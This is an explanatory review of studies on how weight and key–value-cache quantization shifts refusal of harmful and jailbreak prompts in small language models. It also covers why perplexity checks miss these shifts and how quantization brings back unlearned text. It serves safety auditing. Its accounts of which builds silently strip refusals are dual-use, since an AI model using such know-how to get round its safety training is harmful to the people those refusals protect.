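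Errors with the statistical properties of rounding may push Llama-3.2-3B toward refusal more often than not. Its three shuffled builds averaged −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift, while its three Gaussian builds averaged +2.5. MXFP4 lowered its compliance by 16.0 points, although the errors in that build are almost unrelated to those in the default 4-bit build (their cosine similarity is 0.07, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means unrelated patterns). Three shuffled builds are too few to tell whether this tendency exists, and the reported intervals reflect variation between prompts, not between random patterns.

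The half-error build has the most direct practical consequence. It made Llama-3.2-3B 5.8 points less compliant, but the model lost only 0.005 nats per token on harmless replies, so a perplexity check would probably not have caught the change.

Other 4-bit formats produced different shifts in the same models. AWQ shifted Qwen2.5-3B by +4.8 points in the forced start, close to the default build's +6.2, but shifted Llama-3.2-3B by only +1.0 in the free start. Q4_K_M shifted neither model significantly (−1.2 and +2.5 points). The default method with groups of 32 uses the same 5.00 bits per weight as Q4_K_M, yet it shifted Qwen2.5-3B by 4.1 points. Neither Kaya nor Kadadekar could tell from measurements of the models' internal activations which builds would shift.

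Each build has its own rounding errors, so careful audits of different builds of the same model can disagree. Kaya recommends using 8 bits where memory allows and comparing every 4-bit build directly with the original. This advice is based on tests of three small models from two developers, with replies of at most 128 tokens at temperature 0 and a 4-bit model as the judge. Blagojevich and Sunderland didn't test refusal, but they independently found a difference between 8 and 4 bits. In their two models, 8-bit formats changed 0.9% to 2.1% of decisions and 4-bit formats changed 3.5% to 5.8%.

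### Do the results for Llama-3.2-3B conflict?

Kadadekar found that quantizing Llama-3.2-3B lowered its refusal rate by over 20 points, while Kaya found that it lowered the model's rate of compliance with jailbreaks by 10 points. Most of this contradiction disappears when matching builds are compared.

| Study | Build | Harmful prompts | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kadadekar | AWQ, made with AutoAWQ | AdvBench, possibly with jailbreaks | refusal −22.7 |
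| Kadadekar | GPTQ, made with AutoGPTQ | same | refusal −20.9 |
| Kadadekar | Q4_K_M | same | refusal changed by at most 2.7 |
| Kaya | Default 4-bit | jailbreaks | compliance −10.3 |
| Kaya | Default 4-bit | direct requests | compliance −2.0 |
| Kaya | AWQ, made with mlx-lm | jailbreaks | compliance +1.0 |
| Kaya | GPTQ, made with mlx-lm | jailbreaks | compliance −5.2 |
| Kaya | Q4_K_M | jailbreaks | compliance +2.5 |

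The two studies' main results can both be true because they come from different builds. Neither study found a clear change for Q4_K_M, the closest match between their formats.

The results for AWQ and GPTQ are harder to reconcile. Kadadekar found that both greatly reduced refusals, while Kaya found almost no change with AWQ and a shift toward safety with GPTQ. The prompts could explain part of this difference. Full-precision Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45% of Kaya's jailbreaks but only 6.4% of the direct requests, so quantization could remove many more refusals on the direct requests. Kaya didn't test the AWQ and GPTQ builds on those. The builds also came from different programs, which can produce different weights even when they use the same method.

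The test setup may also have caused the losses Kadadekar reports. AWQ and GPTQ choose their rounded values in different ways, yet their losses are similar in each model where both appear in the table: 61.8 and 68.2 points, 22.7 and 20.9, and 15.9 and 12.3. If the effect depended on each build's particular rounding errors, as Kaya's experiments suggest, such close agreement would be surprising. A cause common to both, such as a prompt format that differed from the baseline's, would explain it more easily. Kaya avoided this problem by sending identical tokens to both programs and comparing each build with a full-precision model in the same program. Until someone does the same with Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds, the losses are better evidence of some change in the deployment than of an effect of rounding.

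### Failures of the chat format

Quantization can also damage a model's handling of the chat format. In this format, special markers show where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and alignment training teaches chat models to refuse in conversations formatted this way.

In *Quantization Breaks the Format*, Park, Kim and Lee (2026) studied this in GGUF builds of models meant for phones and similar devices. According to Kaya, they wrote the start of a compliant reply into the model's own turn and found that failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models. This method resembles the forced start, but 2 bits is much harsher compression than 4 bits.

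Kaya found a different failure of this kind at 4 bits. The MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B failed to stop at the end of its reply and went on to write a made-up user message in 10.5% of its replies to 200 harmless prompts. The original never did this, and neither did the MXFP4 builds of the other models. The problem remained in 8.5% of replies when Kaya stored the rounded weights at 16 bits, so it came from the weights and not from the software that ran them. The forced-start test had shown no safety problem in this build, so a refusal rate alone can miss this kind of failure.

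### Larger models

These findings come mostly from small models. Kadadekar's largest had about seven billion weights and Kaya's about four billion. Some 2026 studies used larger models but did not measure refusal after weight quantization. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) reports social-bias tests of quantized models, including Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested refusal in 11 models with up to 72 billion weights, but they quantized the key–value cache, which stores intermediate results from earlier tokens.

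Larger models may be less affected by rounding errors, but the one direct comparison of sizes gives mixed support. Blagojevich and Sunderland found that Q4_K_M changed 5.8% of decisions in a model with 9 billion weights and 3.5% in one with 27 billion. NVFP4, a 4-bit format for Nvidia chips, changed almost the same share in both, 5.8% and 5.7%. Even if quantization changes fewer decisions in larger models, their refusal rates could still shift if most of the changes go in one direction.

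## Why refusal can change while fluency does not

Perplexity is an average over every token in a text, while a refusal can depend on a single token. Suppose a model will begin its reply with either "I can't" or "Sure", and quantization lowers the probability of "I can't" from 60% to 40%. At temperature 0, the model now complies. The log-probability of "I can't" has fallen by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 nats. Spread over a 128-token reply, that is 0.003 nats per token, which would raise perplexity by about 0.3%. The reference texts used to measure perplexity also contain few refusals, so even this small change would usually not appear.

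This explains how a fluency check can miss a change in refusal, but not why refusal changes in one build and not another. To find out why, researchers have studied how close the model's decisions are (their margins), a "refusal direction" in its activations, and the activation channels that carry refusal. Decision margins predict fairly well which decisions will flip. But researchers can't yet use any of these explanations to predict, from the original model alone, whether a build's refusal rate will rise or fall.

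### Decision margins

Let $m$ be a model's score for refusing minus its score for complying. Quantization changes this margin to $m + \varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the decision flips when $\varepsilon$ points against the margin and is larger than it:

$$P(\text{flip} \mid m) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. A decision with no margin flips half the time. With a margin of 0.5σ it flips 31% of the time, and with a margin of 2σ only 2% of the time.

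Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, tested this formula on reward models, which score replies and are used to train chat models. The margin is easy to measure in these models because it is the difference between two replies' scores. They compared 4-bit and full-precision versions of eight reward models. They estimated σ on half of 2,985 pairs of replies and predicted the flips in the other half. The formula overestimated the flip rate in all 30 combinations of model and quantizer, typically by 20% to 45%. But the flips occurred where it predicted, with 89% to 100% of them at margins below 2σ. Given one decision that flipped and one that didn't, the flipped one had the smaller relative margin about 93% of the time.

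Margins also help explain why small models change more. Among the Qwen3 reward models, the share of decisions with margins below 2σ fell from 24.9% at 0.6 billion weights to 7.0% at 8 billion. Over the same range, the flip rate under NF4, a 4-bit format, fell from 6.8% to 1.2%.

The same pattern appears in text generation. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) reports results for two models that fill in many tokens at once, with both weights and activations at 4 bits. Where the margin was below 0.1, 47% of token choices changed in one model and 51% in the other. A normal curve matched the flip rates to within 0.1 and 0.8 points on average, though here the researchers fitted the curve's scale to the same flips. Hua, Lotfi and Chen found in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* that uncertain answers on social-bias tests were 3 to 11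 times as likely to change as confident ones.

When quantization changes a close decision, the model usually switches to what had been its second choice. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) found that quantized models working as agents mostly repeated mistakes they already made at full precision, and only 0.18% of failures were new. If quantization breaks a refusal, the original model was therefore likely close to complying.

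The normal curve works less well for models that express their decisions in words. Shewale and colleagues also tested three chat models as judges, using the difference between the scores for answering "A" and "B" as the margin. For a 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model with round-to-nearest weights, the formula predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did. Many of these had margins of 3σ to 5σ, where the formula predicts almost no flips. Refusal may behave the same way. Kaya, Razan and Shivam (2026) compared random weight noise with real 4-bit errors and found that the noise model predicted too few flips in the first token of a reply. The weakest refusals were still the ones that broke.

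One possible reason is that σ varies from prompt to prompt. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods on web text. The errors of paired methods had an average correlation of 0.82, so texts with large errors under one method tended to have large errors under the other. The size of the original model's internal activations partly predicted which texts these would be.

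The formula adds little to a practical check, because measuring σ requires running the quantized model, and at that point it is simpler to count flips. Shewale and colleagues found that a directly measured flip rate predicted the overall level better on similar data. The original model's margins are still useful for choosing which prompts to test.

### Why noise alone doesn't explain a shift

Noise that favors neither refusal nor compliance can still lower a refusal rate. In the smallest model Shewale and colleagues tested, NF4 quantization turned 133 correct decisions into errors and corrected only 71 errors. Errors were more likely to flip than correct decisions (about 19% against 5%), but there were seven times as many correct decisions to begin with. Similarly, a model that refuses nearly every direct harmful request has many refusals that noise could undo and few compliant responses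 that it could turn into refusals.

Random noise can't account for the shifts that Kaya measured. Qwen2.5-3B rarely continued a harmful reply at full precision, so noise should have raised that rate, but random errors of the same size as the rounding errors barely raised it on average. Llama-3.2-3B started near an even split between refusing jailbreaks and complying with them, so noise should have moved similar numbers of prompts each way, but about four times as many moved toward refusal as toward compliance. If refusing is a choice between two options, noise that averages zero can eliminate at most half of a model's refusals, but three of Kadadekar's builds lost more than half.

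A more general model also lets quantization rescale every margin by a factor $a$ and push them all the same way by an amount $b$:

$$m' = a\,m + b + \varepsilon$$

Shrinking the margins ($a < 1$) makes decisions easier for noise to flip, though it doesn't flip any by itself, because multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign. If every margin shrinks by a fifth, a margin of 2σ becomes 1.6σ, and that decision's chance of flipping rises from 2% to 5%.

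A shift that moves every prompt's margin in the same direction affects the refusal rate more than random noise does. If every prompt has a margin of exactly 1σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and some prompts favor refusing while others favor complying, noise alone flips 16% of each group. If quantization also shifts every margin toward refusal by 0.5σ, 31% of the compliant replies become refusals and only 7% of the refusals become compliant. With groups of equal size, the flips are about as uneven as those in Llama-3.2-3B. A particular pattern of rounding errors can also cause a shift, and reversing the errors would reverse the shift, which fits what Kaya found.

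According to Kaya's summary of *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, a study of sixteen models, Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) argue that quantization shrinks decision margins rather than adding random noise, and that it affects some kinds of decisions more than others. *HiFA4* offers some support. Rounding the attention computation to 4 bits narrowed the gap between the top two answers on TruthfulQA and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, even for questions that every version answered correctly. Noise could cause some of this narrowing, because the runner-up is whichever competing answer the noise raises most. Shewale and colleagues also found shrinkage that varied by quantizer, but accounting for it didn't improve their predictions of flips.

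*Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026) directly tested whether margins shrink and found that quantization shifted them instead. The study used Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that reads a text and a question and gives each answer option a probability. After quantization, a straight-line fit between the old and new margins predicted the share of answers that flipped on new items to within 1.1 percentage points, and the line had shifted rather than flattened. When layers or other parts were removed, the error reached 9 points. Laya isn't a chat model and doesn't refuse requests, so whether refusal margins mostly shift or shrink remains open. Measuring them on every prompt before and after quantization would settle this.

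### The refusal direction

If a push moves many prompts toward or away from refusal, it might be visible inside the model. Arditi and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that they could control refusal through one direction in a model's activations. They found it by averaging the activations for harmful prompts and subtracting the average for harmless ones:

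$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Removing the component along one direction from a model's activations suppresses refusal, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. Wollschläger and colleagues later found several such directions.

Quantization barely rotates the refusal direction. Kadadekar compared the direction in each AWQ and GPTQ build with that in its original model. The cosine similarity was above 0.97 (an angle of less than about 14 degrees) in every build, including those that lost more than half of their refusals. Kaya reports that Chhabra and Khalili (2025) found similarities above 0.99 for 8-bit and AWQ builds.

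But a high cosine is weak evidence that refusal is intact. Suppose quantization adds the same vector $c$ to the activations for every prompt. Then

$$r' = (\mu_{\text{harmful}} + c) - (\mu_{\text{harmless}} + c) = r,$$

so the cosine is exactly 1, even if $c$ moves every prompt far toward compliance. The cosine also ignores the length of $r$, so it would stay at 1 if harmful and harmless prompts moved closer together. It tests whether the model still separates the two kinds of prompt along the same line, while refusal depends on where each prompt falls on that line and on what later layers do with it.

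Kaya measured how far each prompt's activations moved along the original refusal direction just before the reply began, which is a more relevant quantity. A model should comply more when its activations move down this direction and less when they move up. The default 4-bit builds fit this prediction in the two tests where behavior had clearly shifted, but other results did not.

| Model and build | Test | Movement along the refusal direction | Change in compliance (points) |
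| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B, default 4-bit | forced start | −0.80 | +6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MXFP4 | forced start | −0.61 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, default 4-bit | free start | −1.42 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, default 4-bit | free start | +0.13 | −10.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, double error | free start | −0.33 | −17.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, default 4-bit | forced start | +0.11 | 0.0 |

Activations moved most in Qwen2.5-3B with a free start, but its behavior did not change significantly. Doubling Llama's rounding error changed behavior the most, but its activations moved in the wrong direction. Across all builds in each of the two main tests, the rank correlation between movement and compliance was −0.44 for Qwen2.5-3B (15 builds, p = 0.10) and −0.54 for Llama-3.2-3B (14 builds, p = 0.047). Both correlations have the predicted sign, so the refusal direction probably carries some information, but not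 enough to identify which builds' behavior shifts. Several of these builds are also scaled copies of the same error, so the effective sample is even smaller.

Kadadekar's other internal measurements did no better at distinguishing safe builds from dangerous ones. *Technical Report 146*, which describes these experiments in more detail, found that AWQ raised the model's uncertainty about its first token and GPTQ lowered it, yet both produced builds with large losses of refusal. Kadadekar also identified the 5% of neurons in each layer that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts. These neurons had 1.39 times as much quantization error as the others in both safe and dangerous builds.

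These null results don't rule out a real relationship, because with only 11 compressed builds, a correlation has to exceed about 0.6 to be statistically significant. So far, the refusal direction describes how a model represents refusal but doesn't predict which builds will stop refusing.

### Rounding the key–value cache

Xu and colleagues looked for the cause in how rounding treats individual activation channels. They left the weights at 16 bits and quantized the key–value cache. For each earlier token, every layer stores a key vector and a value vector. To produce the next token, the layer compares a query vector with all the keys, uses the result to decide how much attention each earlier token gets, and averages the values accordingly:

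$$\text{attention} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, $d$ is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into shares that add up to 1. In eight of nine models, quantizing the keys alone caused 76% to 102% of the full damage to refusal, so the main problem seems to be that attention goes to the wrong tokens.

The main measure was the share of the original model's refusals that turned into compliance. It doesn't count compliance that turned into refusal, so it can't by itself give the net shift. The results show that either refusal or fluency can degrade with little change in the other. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals of AdvBench requests, while its perplexity was only 1.03 times the original. With a 3-bit cache, LLaMA-3.1-8B's perplexity rose to 31.0, but it lost only 1.7% of its refusals.

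Some larger losses are harder to interpret. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals at 4 bits, but its perplexity was already 1,803 times the original at 6 bits, and a model that damaged should write mostly gibberish. Two human labelers, who counted gibberish as refusal, still found a 90.5% loss. It is hard to see how the perplexity and refusal figures can describe the same model, so the Mistral-7B result is better evidence of a hidden loss. Yi-1.5-9B at 2 bits could no longer distinguish safe XSTest prompts from unsafe ones. It complied with more than half of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused, while its refusals of safe prompts rose from 2.0% to 85.2%.

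#### Outlier channels and the shared step

Each entry in a key vector is a channel, and a few outlier channels vary far more than the rest. Suppose the values span a range of 30 in an outlier channel and a range of 3 in a channel that helps the model recognize harmful requests. Four bits allow 15 steps. If the channels share one scale, each step has size $\Delta = 30/15 = 2$, which leaves the channel with the smaller range only two or three distinct values. With its own scale, that channel would have steps of size 0.2, and the variance of its rounding error, $\Delta^2/12$, would fall from 0.33 to 0.0033.

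Xu and colleagues call the share of error that separate scales remove the per-channel reduction, or PCR. Because the error variance is proportional to the squared range, everything else cancels:

$$\text{PCR}_{\text{MSE}} = 1 - \frac{\overline{R_S^2}}{R^2}$$

$R$ is the largest range of any channel, and $\overline{R_S^2}$ is the average squared range of the channels that carry refusal. In the example, PCR is 1 − 9/900 = 0.99. If the refusal channels are outliers, with ranges within 10% of the largest, PCR can be at most 0.19. The formula assumes that rounding errors are spread evenly across a step. This assumption becomes unreliable when a channel covers only one or two steps, which is the case the formula is meant to explain.

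The same reasoning may explain why perplexity stays flat. Perplexity depends on the whole activation vector, while refusal may depend on a few directions. If those directions carry 1% of the average signal per dimension but receive the same noise, their signal-to-noise ratio is 100 times lower. Xu and colleagues estimate that a signal between 0.1% and 1% of the average would account for the gap they observed.

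In the experiments, PCR was calculated from behavior. The cache was quantized one layer at a time to find the layer where this broke the most refusals. PCR was then measured as how many of those refusals were restored when each channel had its own quantization scale. PCR and the number of sensitive layers are used together to distinguish three types of failure.

| Type of failure | Where the model carries refusal | Do separate scales help? | Examples |
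| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outlier-crushes-safety | In channels with small ranges | Yes | Gemma-2-9B (PCR 100%), DeepSeek-7B (87.5%) |
| Outlier-as-safety | In the outlier channels | Little | None of the 11 models |
| Multi-layer dilution | Across many layers | Not reliably, because damage adds up between layers | Phi-3.5-mini, Yi-1.5-9B |

The middle row is still only a theoretical possibility. It requires a PCR below 30%, and the lowest value in the study was 50%.

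#### What channel geometry predicts

PCR doesn't explain the contrast between Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, because their values are almost the same, at 76.9% (apparently 10 of 13 flips) and 70.0% (apparently 7 of 10). The number of sensitive layers fits better, at 12 of 32 for Mistral-7B and 3 of 32 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. But that pattern doesn't hold in other models. With a 3-bit cache, Yi-1.5-9B lost 19.9% of its refusals with 33 of 48 layers sensitive, while DeepSeek-7B lost 51.6% with only 5 of 30.

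PCR does predict which kind of repair will help a given model. Xu and colleagues calculated it from 20 prompts for most models, and it predicted the right kind of repair on 200 new prompts for all nine main models. It also did so for a model from a family they had not used before. PCR is therefore useful for diagnosis, but it can't be predicted from the geometry alone, because calculating it requires quantizing the model and counting the refusals that break.

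One result directly links quantization error to the refusal direction. At the most sensitive layer, the error pointed along that direction 8.2 times as strongly in a model with low PCR as in one with high PCR. This compares only two models, and Kaya's results are a reason for caution about what such movement means for behavior.

Bit width cannot replace these measurements either. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits. In vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 30.3% of its refusals with one 8-bit floating-point cache format and 7.1% with another, compared with 0.2% for evenly spaced 8-bit values.

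### Where refusal sits in the layers

The cache experiments suggest that refusal depends on different layers in different models, so a compression tool probably can't preserve it by leaving the same few layers alone in every model. The most sensitive layer was the first in Qwen-2.5-7B, the second in Gemma-2-9B and DeepSeek-7B, and the fourth in Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B. In Yi-1.5-9B, it was the 32nd of 48. Quantizing only the first layer's cache to 3 bits broke 68.8% of Qwen's refusals. In Yi, it took the first ten layers together to break 73.5%.

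Qwen's replies diverged at the first token in every case, while Mistral's diverged anywhere from the 1st to the 31st. The example in which a single token determines whether a reply begins with "I can't" or "Sure" therefore fits some models much better than others.

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) looked for safety behavior in the weights by copying some weights from a safety-trained model into a model with the same architecture but no safety training. They did this with two pairs of models and tested the hybrids on 30 prompts from each benchmark, all of which the safety-trained model refused and the other answered.

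Copying the MLP weights, which process each token separately, transferred far more refusal than copying the attention weights, which move information between tokens. On AdvBench, the two hybrids with copied MLP weights refused 27 and 17 of the 30 prompts, while the two with copied attention weights refused 10 and 0. Part of this difference may be because the MLPs in these architectures hold at least four times as many weights as the attention layers. In one pair, copying the MLP weights also led the hybrid to refuse 11 of 30 harmless prompts.

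Zong and colleagues then copied the MLP weights in blocks of four layers, at each step adding whichever block led to the most refusal. Layers 8 to 11, counting from zero, came first in all six searches. But in five of the six, adding more safety-trained blocks sometimes reduced refusal. The weights depend on one another, so the damage from quantizing a whole model may differ from the sum of the damage in each layer.

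The two studies' results conflict less than their different layer numbers suggest. Copying weights shows which ones can create refusal in a model that lacks it, while quantizing a layer's cache shows where errors do the most harm. An error in an early layer passes through every later one, so it can break refusal even if refusal depends mainly on weights in later layers. The comparison between the two Llama models may also mix the effects of safety training with those of general chat training, because the safety-trained model seems to derive from Meta's chat version and the other is the pretrained model.

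Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou argue in *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* that alignment training, rather than architecture, determines whether refusal is concentrated in a few places or spread out. Eleven public models can't establish this, because they differ in both training and architecture. Size seems to matter too, since the 7-billion-weight Qwen-2.5 model failed at 6 bits and below, while the 72-billion-weight version failed at 2 bits. A cleaner test would train copies of one pretrained model with different alignment methods and quantize them all the same way.

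## Whether rounding undoes late training

Many researchers expect quantization to remove alignment first. Alignment training comes last and changes each weight only slightly, so rounding to a coarse grid should give most weights the same values they would have had without it. *DAQ* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weight that is 5.0 in the base model and 5.3 after further training. Rounding to the nearest whole number returns it to 5.

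But this weight started exactly on a grid point. Suppose instead that ten weights start at 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 and so on up to 5.9, and training adds 0.3 to each. Seven still round to the same number as before, while the other three now round to 6 instead of 5. The ten rounded values have therefore risen by 0.3 on average, the same amount that training added.

### Why small changes can survive coarse rounding

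The same holds for any grid. Let $D$ be the distance between grid points and $d$ a smaller shift from training. If a weight's position between grid points is random, the shift carries it across a rounding boundary with probability $d/D$, and its rounded value then jumps by $D$. The average change is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[Q(w+d) - Q(w)] = D \cdot \frac{d}{D} = d,$$

where $Q$ is rounding. Rounding makes the effect of training uneven across weights but doesn't shrink it on average.

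The effect of training is easier to distinguish from rounding noise when more weights share it. Suppose the rounding step $D$ is 0.02 and training shifts each weight by $d = 0.0002$, so that only one rounded weight in a hundred changes. Suppose also that these shifts all push the model's output in the same direction, such as toward refusal. Over $n$ weights, they add up to a signal of $nd$. Each rounding error has a standard deviation of $D/\sqrt{12}$, or about 0.0058, but independent errors partly cancel, so their sum grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$.

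| Weights | Signal from training | Typical rounding noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 833 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 6 |

With a million weights, the signal is about 35 times the noise, but with a hundred weights, the noise is larger than the signal. This calculation does not depend on when the training happened, so rounding can undo any learned behavior that relies on few weights or on small changes to them.

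The derivation assumes that a weight's position on the grid is unrelated to its update. This assumption fails if the weights start on grid points, or if training mostly changes weights so small that they round to zero anyway, and both have happened in practice. The derivation also assumes that no weights are clipped, because a weight beyond the end of the grid can grow without changing its rounded value.

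The table's other assumption is that rounding errors are independent. GPTQ violates this assumption by choosing later roundings to offset earlier errors. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) found that some offsetting also occurs in the layers of pretrained models without GPTQ, since the new error in each block tends to oppose the error coming into it. This offsetting makes the total error smaller than the table suggests. But a few very large activations can make the total larger by magnifying the errors in the weights they multiply.

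### A trained preference that moved both ways

*Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (Masud and Shefa, 2026) tested what rounding does to a small change made late in training. The researchers told a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer pandas and had it write number sequences, then trained other copies on 7,500 of these. The sequences never mentioned pandas, but the trained copies came to prefer pandas anyway, an effect called subliminal learning. Control models learned from sequences written without the panda instruction. A third group learned from ordinary text about pandas, and the researchers stopped that training when the preference was about as strong as in the copies trained on the panda-preferring model's sequences.

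The table gives the average probability that the model answers "panda" when asked for a favorite animal. Each kind of panda training was run twice. HQQ and NF4 are 4-bit quantization methods, and their rounding errors differed in size by only about 4% here.

| Training | 16 bits (%) | HQQ, 8 bits (%) | HQQ, 4 bits (%) | NF4, 4 bits (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controls | 17.3 | 17.1 | 16.9 | 18.1 |
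| Number sequences | 53.1, 55.8 | 56.5, 56.9 | 60.9, 66.9 | 27.9, 29.5 |
| Text about pandas | 50.8, 51.2 | 51.6, 52.1 | 50.0, 51.6 | 53.0, 51.3 |

As the derivation predicts, 99.8% of the change from training survived HQQ and 99.4% survived NF4, measured along the change's original direction. But the preference learned from numbers grew under HQQ and lost most of its strength under NF4. Shuffling HQQ's errors among nearby weights also moved the preference both ways, to between 25% and 77%, so the drop under NF4 may not be a return to the untrained model. The derivation covers only the sum of the errors along the direction of training, while the model's answer also depends on errors in every other direction, which differ from build to build.

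The preference learned from text held steady, although its training had lasted only 9 steps instead of 342 and had changed the weights less. If rounding erased small changes first, this preference should have been more fragile. The two groups also learned from different kinds of data, so the comparison can't show that larger changes are more fragile, but it is hard to reconcile with the late-training argument.

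Rounding can also weaken a learned behavior when it is applied only to weights that training left unchanged. None of the training altered the output layer, which turns the model's final activations into token scores. Quantizing only that layer to 3 bits lowered the preference learned from numbers to about 42%, while the controls stayed at 17%. These results all come from one harmless preference in one model, measured on the first token of the answer.

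### Forgotten text that returns

The best evidence that rounding can undo late training comes from *unlearning*, which trains a model to forget particular material, such as copyrighted books. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested unlearning methods that also try to protect the model's other knowledge. At full precision, the models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, compared with 83% at 4 bits.

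The table shows how much some of these models' continuations of passages from the Harry Potter novels overlapped with the real text, with higher scores meaning more overlap. Gradient ascent (GA) makes the passages less likely, and negative preference optimization (NPO) treats them as examples of bad answers.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
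| After GA, one variant | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| After NPO, one variant | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |

The model that had trained without the novels did not improve at 4 bits, so the recovered text came from memory. Useful knowledge also returned. On a similar test with news articles, the GA variant's score on material it was supposed to keep rose from 23.1 to 45.8, close to the quantized original model's 48.2. Random damage would not raise that score, so the models were moving back toward their state before unlearning.

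Zhang and colleagues explain this with the late-training argument. Unlearning uses small steps to avoid damaging the model, so most weights round to the same 4-bit values as before. But the derivation shows that this isn't enough to undo late training. In the example above, 99% of the rounded weights were unchanged, and the other 1% produced the whole effect.

Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, traced much of the problem to the training software. The program that Zhang and colleagues used stores weights in bf16, a 16-bit format in which the gaps between neighboring values grow with the size of the number. Near 0.02, the gap is about 0.00012. A training step of 0.00001 is less than half of that, so the weight rounds back to its old value each time. Near 0.001, the gap is only 0.0000076, so the same step changes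 the weight.

Unlearning left 83% of the weights unchanged. Of those that changed, 99% were smaller than about 0.004 in absolute value, and a coarse 4-bit grid rounds such weights to zero or almost zero both before and after unlearning. The weights that produced the forgetting were therefore concentrated near zero rather than spread randomly across the grid.

To test this, Yuan and Yuan changed only how the program stored the weights. Their version rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that preserve each step on average, as in the derivation. They compared models stopped at a similar point, before either had forgotten everything. After 4-bit quantization, the memorization score rose from 9.1 to 34.0 with ordinary storage, but only from 10.8 to 12.8 with random rounding.

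They also trained a model with one billion weights entirely in 32-bit arithmetic, allowing only some weights to change. When these were the weights nearest zero, 4-bit quantization brought back 26.2 points of forgotten material. It brought back none when the same number of weights were chosen at random (−0.9 points) or when the largest weights were chosen (−1.5 points).

Storage is only part of the explanation. The models with random rounding also changed more in total, which may have protected them. In another test with the smaller model, raising the learning rate by 40% cut the recovery from 26.3 to 7.4 points, even though almost all the changed weights were still near zero. When Yuan and Yuan used simple round-to-nearest with very large groups of weights, random rounding during training removed only 30% to 50% of the recovery. Most of Zhang and colleagues' results come from round-to-nearest,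 so some of what they saw may have another cause.

The number of weights that share a scale also affects how much memorized text returns. In one GPTQ experiment, the memorization score rose from 9.1 to 19.2 when a whole row of weights shared a scale, but only to 11.2 with groups of 128. Some other unlearning methods also withstand quantization better. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) left a score of 5.8 on the news articles at 4 bits, compared with 46.4 for the quantized original model, and *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits.

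Alignment training could suffer the same loss if it stored weights the same way. Yuan and Yuan found this in a small experiment that trained a Qwen2.5 model to refuse. Standard mixed-precision training avoids the problem by keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights, so the unlearning results don't show that refusal in ordinary chat models is equally vulnerable.

### The theory of elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) give a different reason to expect alignment to disappear first. They argue that a disturbed model falls back toward whatever it learned from the most data, and a model is trained on far more data in pretraining than in alignment training. They call this tendency *elasticity*.

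Their measure comes from data compression. A program can use a language model's predictions to store text in fewer bits. It stores a token that the model gave probability $p$ in $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. The *compression rate* is the encoded length divided by the original length, so it falls as the model learns to predict a dataset.

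The theory treats one model as compressing three datasets together: a large one for pretraining, a small one for alignment, and an even smaller one that disturbs the model. By the main theorem, if the pretraining data are $k$ times as large as the alignment data, the disturbance changes the compression of the alignment data about $k$ times as fast as that of the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches more.

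The proof assumes that the datasets are independent and that the probabilities of token sequences in each follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few sequences are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues call this the theory's main limitation. There also seems to be a sign error. The proof shows that the theorem's normalized rate, which is a constant minus the compression rate, rises for both datasets. Ji and colleagues interpret the rise as worse compression, but by their own formula it means better compression.

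The experiments don't depend on the proof. In one, the researchers trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B first on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe replies and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe examples started out safer but lost their safety faster. The same pattern appeared with positive and negative movie reviews, and the effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

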